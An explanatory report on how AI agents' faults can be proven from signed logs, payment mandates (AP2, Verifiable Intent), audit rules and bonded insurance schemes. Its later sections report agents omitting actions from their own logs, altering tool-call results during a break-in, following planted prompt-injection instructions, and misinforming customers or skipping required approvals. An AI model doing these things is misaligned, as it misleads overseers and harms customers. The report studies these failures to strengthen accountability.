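2. **Any reasonable observer would agree on it, but a blockchain can't verify it.** If a price service reports that a bitcoin is worth one dollar, everyone can see that this is wrong. Observers can check some of these faults at any time, but others only as they happen, such as a network's refusal to process somebody's transaction.
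3. **Only the victim knows.** Suppose someone divides a secret among several computers, and the operators combine the pieces and read it. The owner may discover that the secret is out, but an outsider can't tell whether the operators are guilty or the owner is lying.

A malformed certificate belongs in the first class, since its own contents prove the fault. An unauthorised certificate seems to belong in the third, because only the bank knows that it never agreed to it. An outsider can't rule out that the bank ordered the certificate and is now lying.

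Browser makers punish CAs for unauthorised certificates, although Eigen Labs concludes that nobody can punish faults in the third class and that designers can only try to prevent them. The CA's validation records make this punishment possible. If the CA has none, any reasonable observer would side with the bank, so the complaint moves from the third class to the second. Fina's certificates for unregistered names were in the second class from the start, because anyone could look the names up.

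The same test gives these results for agents:

| Fault | Who can establish it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signs two exclusive reservations for the same room and time | Anyone, by proof | The two messages and the rule are enough |
| The provider runs a cheaper model than it promised | Anyone, by proof, if the model is deterministic; otherwise reasonable observers | A re-run either matches exactly or gives statistical evidence |
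| The agent tells a customer that the restaurant is in a different city | Reasonable observers, at any time | The address is public |
| The agent ignores all customers for a day | Reasonable observers, if they tried to contact it that day | The silence may leave no record |
| The agent places a standing order for flour that the owner didn't want | Only the owner | The order looks like one the owner did want |
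| The agent gives the owner's recipes to a competitor | Only the owner, if anyone | A former cook could also have leaked them |

The cheaper model is a borderline case. Eigen Labs put running a specific piece of AI code in the second class because an exact penalty rule for it is hard to write. Engineers at the company later built EigenAI, which reduces the question to whether two outputs are identical. But a committee still votes on the answer, and the system assumes that members with at least two thirds of the deposits are honest.

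The flour order is the closest match to an unauthorised certificate. The owner says they never wanted it, and the wholesaler may suspect the owner changed their mind when flour became cheaper. A CA must keep proof that it checked before signing, but the agent doesn't have to keep an equivalent record. If the agent had to get the owner's signed approval for every standing order, the wholesaler could ask to see it, and a missing approval would count against the restaurant.

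### Missed deadlines and missing entries

Proving that somebody failed to do something is harder. CT makes it possible to prove that a log operator broke its promise to include a certificate by a deadline, because the operator could keep that promise only by adding the certificate to the log, which anyone can check.

Signed records alone can't prove that a wholesaler broke a promise to deliver flour to a restaurant by noon on Friday. If the flour doesn't arrive, the restaurant can show a stranger the signed promise, but the stranger can't check whether the flour came. The two sides could agree that a delivery counts only if the wholesaler gets a signed receipt by noon. A missing receipt would then establish a breach, but the restaurant could take the flour and refuse to sign. To prevent this, they would need a carrier that both trust to record the delivery.

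PeerReview treats silence differently from a wrong answer for this reason. Witnesses "expose" a computer when they can prove it broke the rules, but only "suspect" one that doesn't reply, since a slow network would look the same. Other computers can refuse to deal with a suspect until it answers. Buterin and Griffith make a similar distinction. A validator who double-signs loses its whole deposit at once, while one who stops voting loses it gradually. *SoK* (2025), a survey of signed promises about future blockchain transactions, warns that penalties for inactivity can fall on an honest operator whose server has gone down. Such penalties may still be worth having, but paying one isn't evidence of misconduct.

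The other kind of omission is an action that the agent took and left out of its log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm that requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and contains three such emails. The firm's mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, recorded four from the agent's account.

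Zhao proves that no auditor could have confirmed compliance from the agent's log alone. The log would be identical whether the agent sent only the logged emails that month or also sent an unapproved one and left it out. The auditor must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and "the firm complied" would be wrong in the second. More signatures wouldn't help, because an omitted email has no entry to sign. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the software caught all 28.

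Disproving compliance takes much less evidence than proving it. One unapproved email from the agent is enough, provided that the list of approvals is complete. The fourth email in the example isn't quite enough, because the gateway shows which account sent it, but a person might have been using the same account. Zhao therefore leaves the verdict undecided.

The surest remedy is to make unlogged actions impossible. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) requires this and says that instructing an agent to log itself isn't enough. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders that number every entry on each of an agent's channels, so an auditor who finds entries 16 and 18 knows that 17 is missing. But an agent that finds an unrecorded channel can still act without leaving a gap in the numbering.

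The people and services an agent deals with can also keep evidence. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. One receipt can reveal an action the agent didn't report, but the agent's owner can't be sure they have every receipt, because the log's operator could withhold some.

The restaurant could make its omissions provable by signing a statement at the end of each month that its log is complete. If the law firm then produced a signed email from March that wasn't in the March log, the restaurant would have contradicted itself, just as it did with the two reservations.

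### How much of what people fear is provable?

*The Agent Economy* (2026) asks who would be liable if a trading agent crashed a market, a delivery drone injured bystanders, or an agent collected and sold personal data without consent. Signed records alone would settle very little in these cases. The trading agent's orders could all be valid and consistent with one another. The drone's log might show which route it chose, but a court would still have to decide whether the choice was careless. The data seller's fault comes closest to being provable. If the agent had signed a promise never to sell the data, a signed record of the sale would contradict that promise, but the buyer has little reason to show that record to anyone.

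Even an unusually full record may not be enough to prove fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers an agent that responded to criticism by publishing a personal attack on the critic. Investigators might have the agent's configuration files, drafts, prompts and publication times. They would still have to decide how much freedom the operator had knowingly given the agent, whether the operator had ignored warning signs, and whether someone should have reviewed the post.

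Cochinescu acknowledges that the system can't catch a party that lies consistently, because the lies never contradict each other. It can prove that a party double-booked, that figures don't add up, or that a provider secretly substituted a cheaper model. These faults matter a good deal to businesses whose agents trade with strangers, but they are a small part of what worries people about AI agents.

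New rules can make more faults provable. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a storage network whose members choose how much space to contribute. A member who contributes nothing defeats the network's purpose, but if the rules allow that, the witnesses have no fault to expose. Once the rules set a minimum contribution, the witnesses can prove that the member is breaking them.

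## Can permission be written so that exceeding it is a plain fact?

Only the restaurant owner knew that the standing order for flour was unwanted. Suppose the owner had signed a note saying the agent could buy up to 50 kilos of flour a month. If the agent then ordered 200 kilos, anyone holding the note and the order could see that the agent had exceeded its permission. They wouldn't have to take the owner's word for it, because the owner would have written the limit down before the agent acted.

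Engineers call a signed, machine-readable note of this kind a mandate. Payment companies have a particular reason to want mandates, because somebody has to bear the loss when a customer disputes a charge, and existing payment systems are built on the assumption that the customer made the purchase personally.

### How an agent buys a pair of trainers

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Descriptions from 2025 use the outdated names intent mandate, cart mandate and payment mandate. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. An open mandate sets limits, and a closed mandate approves one particular purchase.

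The sample mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allow an agent to buy one pair of gold trainers, women's size 9, from one shop, for at most $200, within an hour. The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model behind it, shows them to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or a similar check. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
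2. The agent finds the trainers for $199. The shop signs a checkout, which lists the item, the price and the delivery and return terms.
3. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, which ties them to that sale and to each other.
4. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card details, and sometimes to the card network too. They check the signatures and test the payment against each limit. If it passes, the provider releases a payment credential.
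5. The agent sends that credential and both Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop confirms that the hash matches the checkout it signed and tests the basket against each limit. Its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this sale and takes the money.
6. The shop issues a Checkout Receipt and the processor issues a Payment Receipt. If a test fails, the receipt records an error instead.

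When the user is present, they can approve the finished checkout themselves. The closed mandates then need no limits, because the user has seen exactly what they are buying.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so every test must run in ordinary deterministic code. Arguing well therefore doesn't help an agent get a $250 purchase past a $200 limit.

The signature on the open mandate doesn't necessarily prove that the user approved it, because it may come from either the user or an agent provider that the shop and the credential provider have agreed to trust. The key in the sample mandates is labeled as an agent provider's. One company may also run both the agent and the trusted surface. If the user later denies having approved a $200 limit, the only evidence of approval may come from the company whose agent spent the money.

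### Limits that a program can test

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines the first two limits below, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the rest.

| Limit | What the verifier tests |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The shop is on the list |
| Line items | The basket contains exactly the listed products and quantities, matched by product ID |
| Allowed payees | The business receiving the money is on the list |
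| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list |
| Allowed initiation providers | The company that starts the payment is on the list |
| Amount range | The payment is between a minimum and a maximum |
| Budget | This payment and all earlier ones under the mandate don't exceed a total |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the agent hasn't made too many |
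| Execution date | The payment falls within a set period |
| Reference | The payment belongs to a sale made under the matching Checkout Mandate |

Developers can add other limits, but they must supply an algorithm for testing each one, so a program can check every limit. If an agent signs a closed mandate for $250 under an open mandate for $200, anyone can prove the breach from the two documents, as with the two reservations for the dining room. The documents are also evidence against a credential provider that let the payment through. If everyone applies the tests properly, no forbidden purchases go through, so any purchases that users still complain about will have passed the tests.

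Some requests don't fit the table. AP2 gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A program can test the price, but it can't test "close to the main stage" until someone turns that into, say, a list of acceptable seats. AP2 describes the tests as checking that a purchase matches the user's intent, but they check only that it matches the limits.

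Numeric limits also need a clear unit. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, so a maximum of 20000 means $200, yet an example under the definition has a maximum of 100.50. The definition of the budget gives no unit, and its example is 1000.00. If one company's software writes a budget of 20000 to mean $200, and another's reads it as dollars, the agent can spend $20,000 and pass the test. A CA and a browser don't have this problem with a domain name.

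A budget also needs a verifier who can see all the spending. A shop can't check a budget because it sees only its own sales. The credential provider can keep a running total, as AP2 requires. But if a user lists two cards from different providers, neither provider sees the total unless they share their records.

### The evidence in a dispute

If the user disputes the purchase of the trainers, somebody has to collect the two mandates and the two receipts. The agent or the shop can supply the checkout documents. The agent, the credential provider, the card network or the payment processor can supply the payment documents. AP2 requires whoever examines them to repeat the shop's tests, recompute the hash of the checkout, and confirm that the payment belongs to that checkout and each receipt to its mandate. If everything matches, the documents can serve as evidence of what the user and each company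 saw.

This would expose a shop that tried to substitute a more expensive basket after the sale, but it wouldn't show what the shop put in the box. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) separates evidence that a request was authorised from evidence of what somebody then carried out. The paper's prototype lets an agent prove that its request satisfies a policy without revealing the private details behind it. But a successful proof, like a successful Checkout Receipt, doesn't rule out the shop sending silver trainers.

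AP2 doesn't specify how to decide disputes, how long anyone must keep the documents or how the parties should retrieve them. CAs must keep their validation records for years, but a shop may have deleted the mandate by the time a user discovers a bad purchase.

The card industry is working on part of this problem. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip card specifications, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised, information that shops, card issuers and networks don't routinely share with one another today.

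### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google announced a related specification on 5 March 2026. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, explains the difference between the two by saying that AP2 defines how a user's consent is expressed and shared, and Verifiable Intent defines how to prove it. The draft, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), has three layers when the agent acts alone:

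| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | The user's limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final checkout, for the shop | About five minutes |

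Each layer names the key that must sign the next one, so a shop can trace the agent's signature back to the credential provider, much as a browser traces a certificate back to a root CA. If the user approves the final purchase in person, the third layer is unnecessary. The second layer then contains the actual basket and price, and expires after about fifteen minutes.

Mastercard distinguishes limits that a machine enforces (the amount, payee and merchant) from descriptions that only inform (the product's name, brand, colour and size). The user's signature covers both, so changing "blue" to "red" afterwards would break the signature, but no program has to refuse a red product when the description says "blue".

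The difference matters for the purchases that Mastercard advertises. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, gives the example of asking an agent for a particular item in the right size, and promises an audit trail that will settle disputes "quickly and fairly". If the wrong size arrives, the audit trail should help, because a person can read which size the user asked for. But size is one of the descriptions, so the payment would have gone through. In AP2's sample mandate, the size is part of the product ID, so the shop's test would catch the error. Whether the wrong size is a machine-checkable violation therefore depends on which field contains the size.

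Mastercard leaves dispute resolution out of the specification, along with key management, credential provider enrolment, message transport, agent platform interfaces and compliance with payment regulations. A shop and a bank could agree that every signature is valid and still have no rule for which of them refunds the customer.

### Comply, violate or undecidable

Comparing an action with a mandate can also be inconclusive. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". An auditor who tests a record against such a rule may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is not enough to decide.

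Undecidable means the record lacks something the rule depends on. To apply the approval rule, the auditor has to know when the agent used the tool and whether the user had already approved. If the log's format has no place for approvals, the auditor can't apply the rule to any tool call, however many the log contains.

Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields a rule needs, and let R be all the fields that an auditor can recover about the relevant steps. The rule is decidable only if

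F ⊆ R

If even one field in F is missing from R, the verdict is undecidable. The same is true of every other rule that needs that field, so a log that omits approvals makes every rule about approval uncheckable. Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, and it follows almost immediately from their definition of a decidable rule, but it's a useful warning to anyone designing a log. The problem differs from Zhao's missing email, which was an entry left out of the log, because a log can contain every entry and still not record a field that the rule needs.

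Recording more fields needn't slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each tool call before it runs and records its arguments, output, time and verdict. The program added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

Extra fields help only with rules that a machine can apply. Nian and colleagues say their method can't handle rules such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer". Even if a log contained the full text of every email, it might not settle whether "the tall dentist on Mill Lane" identifies someone.

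### Five grocery purchases

Dana wants an agent to spend up to $200 a month on groceries at two shops, Ashby's and Milltown Market. In AP2, a mandate's budget never resets, so $200 would be the limit for the whole mandate. Setting the recurrence to "monthly" would allow only one payment a month. Dana's best option is probably to sign a new mandate each month, with a $200 budget, an expiry date and recurrence set to "on demand". Under Verifiable Intent, mandates last up to 30 days, so a monthly mandate could cover all of June but would leave one day of July uncovered.

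"Groceries" is harder still, because AP2 has no limit for categories of goods. Dana could list every product by ID, but the test for line items requires exact quantities and doesn't let the agent split the list across several shopping trips. A developer would have to add a limit for categories. The sample checkout in AP2's documentation gives each product's ID, title, price and quantity but no category. Shops would have to add that field too, or the category rule would be undecidable for every purchase.

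Suppose all this has been sorted out, and Dana signs a mandate with three rules for June:

1. The agent may spend at most $200, counting everything it buys.
2. It may buy only from Ashby's and Milltown Market.
3. It may buy only items that the shop labels as food.

The agent uses Dana's saved card, so nobody checks the purchases in advance. At the end of the month, an auditor compares the record with the mandate.

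| Date | Shop | Amount | Total so far | Items in the record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Ashby's | $62 | $62 | Vegetables, rice and milk, all labelled food | Comply |
| 8 June | Dell's Deli | $18 | $80 | Bread and cheese, both labelled food | Violate (rule 2) |
| 14 June | Milltown Market | $45 | $125 | None | Undecidable (rule 3) |
| 20 June | Ashby's | $40 | $165 | Twenty tins of sardines, labelled food | Comply |
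| 27 June | Milltown Market | $70 | $235 | Pasta, fruit and coffee, all labelled food | Violate (rule 1) |

The purchase from Dell's Deli is a plain violation, and the auditor doesn't need to ask Dana to establish that. Dana might not mind, perhaps because Ashby's had closed early and the children needed sandwiches. Dana can forgive the agent, much as a domain owner can later approve an unexpected certificate, but the agent still went outside the mandate.

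The last purchase took the total $35 over the limit. The auditor needs the dates to attribute the overspending to that purchase. If the record gave only the month, the amounts would still prove that the agent had overspent, but any of the five purchases could have been the last. Checking a budget also depends heavily on complete records. If the agent had left out the first purchase, the total would have been $173 and every budget test would have passed.

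On 14 June the agent spent $45 at a permitted shop, within the budget, but its record doesn't show what it bought. The shop, Milltown Market, also sells candles and garden tools. The auditor can apply the first two rules but not the third, and so can't decide whether the purchase as a whole was permitted. Dana may know what was bought from looking in the kitchen, and the shop may have an itemised receipt. Either could settle the question, but the auditor would then be using more than the agent's record.

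Someone has to choose whether undecidable purchases count as compliant or as violations. If they count as compliant, a careless or dishonest agent provider benefits from keeping poor records. If they count as violations, an agent that bought only carrots would be blamed for a shop's missing label. A fourth rule would help: "The agent may not complete a purchase without an itemised receipt." The purchase on 14 June would then violate it, whatever the agent bought.

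Dana also helped the auditor by writing three short rules instead of one long one. Suppose the only rule were "buy only food, and only from Ashby's or Milltown Market", and the record showed a visit to Dell's Deli with no items listed. The visit breaks the rule whatever the agent bought. But the rule needs a category field, which the record lacks, so applying Nian and colleagues' proposition literally gives "undecidable". With separate rules for shops and categories, the auditor can find the violation.

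Dana hates fish, but the agent complied with the rules when it bought the sardines, because they were labelled as food, came from a permitted shop and kept spending under the limit. The auditor hasn't made a mistake, and no extra field in the record would change the verdict, because none of the three rules excludes fish. Dana can add "no fish" in July, but for June Dana is in the same position as the restaurant owner with the flour.

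Delegation adds another difficulty. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace authority from the user through the operator, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool that acts. In a well-designed system, that authority never grows along the way. Suppose Dana's agent appoints one sub-agent for each shop and gives both of them the $200 limit. If each spends $150, neither exceeds its own limit, but together they spend $300 of Dana's money. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems. The agent could give each sub-agent $100, which makes overspending impossible but leaves money unspent if Ashby's is cheap that month. An auditor would also need a record of who delegated what. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a sub-agent's action but not the agent that assigned it,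 so the auditor can't tell who was responsible. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between agents.

### Narrow and broad mandates

Dana could have prevented the sardine purchase by signing a narrower mandate. The mandate for the trainers was about as narrow as possible, with one product, one shop, a maximum price and an hour to buy it. Almost anything the user didn't want would have violated it, which is close to the situation with certificates.

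But a mandate like that leaves the agent very little to decide. If Ashby's runs out of Dana's usual milk, any sensible person would buy another brand. An agent with a fixed list would have to skip the milk or ask Dana to sign again. AP2 does allow several acceptable products for each item, such as red or blue shoes, which covers substitutions Dana can foresee but not a brand the shop has just started selling. Dana would also have to keep the list up to date, which may take longer than doing the shopping.

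Narrow mandates also produce unhelpful violations. An agent told to buy a particular milk breaks the rule as plainly by buying a different milk as by buying a television. Auditors who see many trivial violations may stop paying attention, as Cloudflare's staff did with their certificate alerts.

A broad mandate has the opposite problem. With "$200 at two shops", the agent can reorder the usual milk, try another brand, take advantage of a sale or adjust for guests, which is presumably why Dana wanted an agent. But it could also spend the whole $200 on sardines and still comply. The broader the mandate, the less an auditor learns from the verdict "comply". If the mandate were "buy whatever you think I need", no purchase could violate it.

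A category such as "food" offers a compromise because it allows substitutions but forbids televisions. However, someone has to decide which products belong in it. If Ashby's labels vitamin sweets as food and Milltown Market labels them as medicine, the same purchase complies with the rule at one shop and violates it at the other. The shop also has a reason to label generously, because it earns money when the sale goes through. The auditor can prove how the shop labeled the product, but Dana meant the rule to limit what the agent bought.

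Another compromise is to let somebody stop and ask the user. Under AP2, a shop that isn't sure it can meet the request, for example because the user didn't name a specific product, can require the user to confirm. This is worth the trouble for an expensive purchase, because the user sees the actual item and their approval goes into the record. But if the agent asked about every tin, Dana would probably start approving without looking, and the signature would be much weaker evidence of what Dana wanted.

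Dana's first approval has a similar weakness. In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate from what it thinks the user wants, and the user approves it. If the agent has misunderstood, the mandate will include the mistake, and a purchase that follows from it will comply. Dana has a good chance of noticing the mistake if the mandate is short and narrow. A list of 80 product IDs is just as narrow but much harder to read. "$200 at two shops" is easy to read, but it is too broad to show that the agent thinks Dana likes fish.

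How broad a mandate should be probably depends on how much a bad purchase costs and how easily Dana can undo it. For a mortgage payment or a prescription, an exact mandate is worth the inconvenience, because the user knows exactly what they want and a mistake could be serious. For groceries, Dana may reasonably prefer an occasional unwanted order, such as twenty tins of sardines, to signing a new mandate every time Ashby's runs out of milk.

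## How many violations by agents can be detected from their records?

Dana's auditor reached a clear verdict on four out of five purchases, but Dana had written the rules with the record in mind. Most agents follow policies written in ordinary prose and keep whatever logs their developers found useful. To find out how often a program can catch violations from such logs, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues ran fixed checks on the records of three sets of test tasks in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). The checks flagged 451 of the 709 runs that contained a violation (63.6 per cent). With better-structured records, they flagged 566 (79.8 per cent).

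Both figures mix attacks with ordinary mistakes. The rate for ordinary mistakes is much lower.

### A promise with money behind it

The checks are part of a system for compensating people whose agents misbehave. These people now depend mostly on the agent provider's goodwill. Hua and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, and that the provider may hold the logs containing the evidence for a claim.

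Under their system, the provider puts up money in advance. Suppose it sells an email assistant and promises that the assistant will write only to people on a certain list:

1. The provider registers the promise on a blockchain. The promise consists of a test, the settings for the test (here, the list of permitted recipients) and a fixed payout, say 0.1 ether. The test is a short program that reads a trace and returns "satisfied" or "violated". The provider also deposits a reserve, say 1 ether. The blockchain stores hashes of the test and its settings, so the provider can't quietly change either.
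2. While the assistant works, recording software notes each tool call, its arguments, its result and any approval. After every record, the software signs a checkpoint, a hash that covers everything so far, and sends it to the user. It also puts checkpoints on the blockchain, by default after ten new records or thirty seconds.
3. A user who thinks the assistant broke the promise files a claim, adding a bond and the newest checkpoint they hold.
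4. The provider has three days to send the trace and the settings to an independent verifier. The verifier compares them with the checkpoints and runs the test.
5. If the test returns "violated", the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If it returns "satisfied", the provider keeps the bond.

Recording adds less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call, filing a claim cost about half a cent in fees, and the verifier takes about a third of a second to check a trace of 10,000 records.

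Hua and colleagues wrote tests for five kinds of promise:

- **Authorisation:** the agent takes no destructive action, such as a deletion, without prior permission for it.
- **Scope:** the agent acts only on permitted targets.
- **Payment:** the agent pays only approved merchants and stays under a cap on each payment.
- **Recipients:** the agent sends data only to people or places on a list.
- **Action limits:** the agent stays within limits on the number of actions, the total amount or the number of repeated calls.

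"Never send money to account 183509" can be a promise of this kind. The system excludes rules like "Never send money to people I don't like" because someone would have to interpret them.

A user gets 0.1 ether regardless of the damage, whether the stray email contained a lunch menu or a list of clients. A reserve of 1 ether covers only ten claims, so if a faulty update makes the assistant misbehave for fifty users, the last forty have to wait until someone adds money. A dishonest provider that knew how to trigger a violation could do so in its own sessions and collect the reserve before any real customer filed a claim. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the provider could do it only once, since everyone can see when the reserve is empty.

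### Who loses when the record is missing

If the provider doesn't send the trace within three days, or sends one that doesn't match the checkpoints, the verifier rules against the provider and the user is paid as if the agent had broken the promise. A payout therefore doesn't prove the agent did anything wrong. A CA that can't produce its validation records is in a similar position when a bank disputes a certificate.

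The rule gives the provider a reason to keep good records and to protect them from its own agent, which might tamper with them. Agents have done this before. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of a 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

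Hua and colleagues tested the rule by filing sixteen claims on a live blockchain. In two cases, the agent had written a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider had deleted the record of it before putting any hash on the blockchain. One user had kept no signed checkpoint, and that claim failed because the remaining trace showed no violation. The other user had kept a checkpoint that the shortened trace couldn't reproduce, so that claim succeeded.

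To stop a provider from running a call without recording it, the software signs an announcement before each call and waits until the user's program has stored it.

All of this assumes the provider has installed the recording software correctly on every path the agent can use. If the provider leaves one tool unconnected, the user has no evidence of calls to that tool. The rule covers missing records but not missing fields. Nian and colleagues showed that if a log has no field for approvals, nobody can decide from it whether an agent broke a rule about them. But the provider can avoid this problem by never promising anything about approvals.

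*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system, Recourse, in which the provider must name a method of repair in advance, such as restoring a database from a snapshot. After the repair, the deposit pays for the remaining loss under a formula, such as a set amount per lost row and per minute of downtime. Recourse sorts evidence into four grades. Claims can settle automatically if anyone can recheck the evidence from public data, or if the company that runs the affected service has signed it. If only the agent operator's own software has signed it, the claim goes to an arbitrator. If the claimant offers only an unsupported account, the contract's default applies. Weak evidence therefore leads to a hearing, whereas under Hua and colleagues' rule missing evidence loses the case. Recourse excludes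 leaked data, irreversible transfers and damaged reputations, because nobody can repair them or cap the loss in advance.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse on simulated faults. It cut uncompensated losses by 49.8 per cent compared with permission checks and local repair alone, but an ordinary escrow company using the same payout formula would have achieved the same reduction. The figure measures compensation for known losses, so it can't be compared with a detection rate. In the simulation, the loss was about five times as large when nobody challenged inflated claims, which shows how much automatic settlement depends on somebody checking them.

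### Attackers, airline customers and office work

Hua and colleagues tested their checks on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems.

In AgentDojo, an agent performs tasks in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel software. Some of the text it reads contains instructions planted by an attacker, such as an order to transfer money. Combining 97 tasks with 35 attacker goals gives 949 cases. A run counts as a violation if the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

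In τ³-bench, an agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop, and talks to a simulated customer while following a policy document. The policy requires it, for example, to get confirmation before making changes and to check whether an order is eligible for cancellation. The 164 tasks include no attacks on the agent.

ClawsBench gives an agent 60 office tasks in simulated workplace services, again with a list of rules to follow.

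Two fairly small open models, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, were the agents in the first two benchmarks. For ClawsBench, the researchers used a stronger model, GLM-5.2, inside OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to its tools. The researchers read each policy and wrote a promise for every rule that a program could check from the tool calls, which gave 21 promises for the airline and 9 for the shop.

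AgentDojo's software can detect whether an attack succeeded, but τ³-bench and ClawsBench mostly check whether the agent finished the task. Hua and colleagues therefore had three language models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) label whether each run broke a rule, and used the majority label. Two people then labelled 30 runs from each benchmark and settled their own disagreements. Their final labels matched the models' majority label on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs.

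The second figure is worse than it sounds, because the models had found only one of the five violations that the people found in their ClawsBench sample.

Models can also report too many violations. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model judge compliance with four rules in a simulated flight-booking service. The model reported violations in 77 per cent of cases, while two human annotators, who almost always agreed with each other, found them in 20 per cent. Hua and colleagues used three stronger models and a majority vote. The human check on τ³-bench is reassuring, but it covered only 30 of 327 runs.

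### What the pooled figure hides

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with ordinary records | Caught with structured records | False alarms (ordinary records) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not tested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20 of 298 (6.7%) |

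The total of 566 counts AgentDojo at its ordinary figure.

AgentDojo accounts for three fifths of the violating runs and nearly nine tenths of the detections made from ordinary records. Running every customer-service task twice, with the same results each time, would have lowered the pooled rate from 64 to about 51 per cent without making the checks any worse.

The checks do well against planted attacks, which is unsurprising because an attacker usually wants the agent to send something to a new destination, and that destination appears in a field of the tool call. The researchers took their lists of permitted recipients from the simulated accounts before the attack, so the attacker's address wasn't on them. One of their promises forbids messages containing a specific phishing link, and a provider could hardly have written that promise before seeing the attack.

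The τ³-bench figure is the better guide to ordinary misconduct. The agents broke at least one rule in 274 of 327 runs without any encouragement from an attacker, and the checks caught only 49 of those 274. Even this slightly overstates how well the checks work, because a run counts as caught if they find any violation in it. In five of the 49 runs, the rule the check flagged wasn't among those the labelling models had agreed were broken.

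ClawsBench adds little evidence about the detection rate. It has only eight violating runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 75%, and the human check suggests that those runs may have been misidentified.

Fixed rules did somewhat better in a separate comparison. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested eight of them on agents' records. The rules caught two thirds of all faults and 43 per cent of those classed as silent, with no false alarms. They missed every case in which the agent used the wrong tool in an otherwise sensible way, because no rule specified which tools to use in which order.

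### What the customer agreed to, and what the agent said

Most of the violations that the checks missed in τ³-bench involved the conversation. An agent would cancel a booking without asking the customer to confirm, and the tool call looked the same as when the customer had said yes.

Hua and colleagues therefore gave the agent an approval tool. The agent submits the exact proposed change, the customer accepts or refuses it, and the software records the answer. They also recorded customers' reasons for cancelling, which matter under the airline's policy. Promises checked against the approval record revealed violations in 136 runs, and those checked against the cancellation reason revealed violations in 14.

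Most of the improvement therefore comes from one rule, which requires the agent to get approval before changing the database. That rule also changed, because the researchers edited three sentences of the policy to tell the agent about the new tools and labelled the runs against the edited version. An agent that asked in the chat, got a "yes" and went ahead without using the approval tool would presumably fail the new check, although the customer had agreed. That may be a fair rule for a business that wants evidence, but some of the violations it exposes could be cases where the agent had approval and only failed to use the tool.

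The structured records still left 110 violating runs undetected. In 81 of them, detecting the violation required knowing whether the agent had made up something it told the customer or had gotten it from the customer or the tools. In another 17, it required knowing whether the agent should have handled the request at all. Adding a field to the records doesn't help in these cases, because someone has to understand what the agent wrote.

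False statements make up a large share of agents' violations in customer service. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs that an earlier version of the same benchmark had counted as successes. Depending on the model and the task, between 27 and 78 per cent of them contained a violation. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 such cases in the airline tasks. Misstatements of policy or data made up 35 per cent of the violations by GPT-5, 55 per cent of those by Mistral-Large-3 and 65 per cent of those by Kimi-K2-Thinking. The models invented refund rules, prices and confirmation numbers. The airline's database could be correct even when the agent had misinformed the customer.

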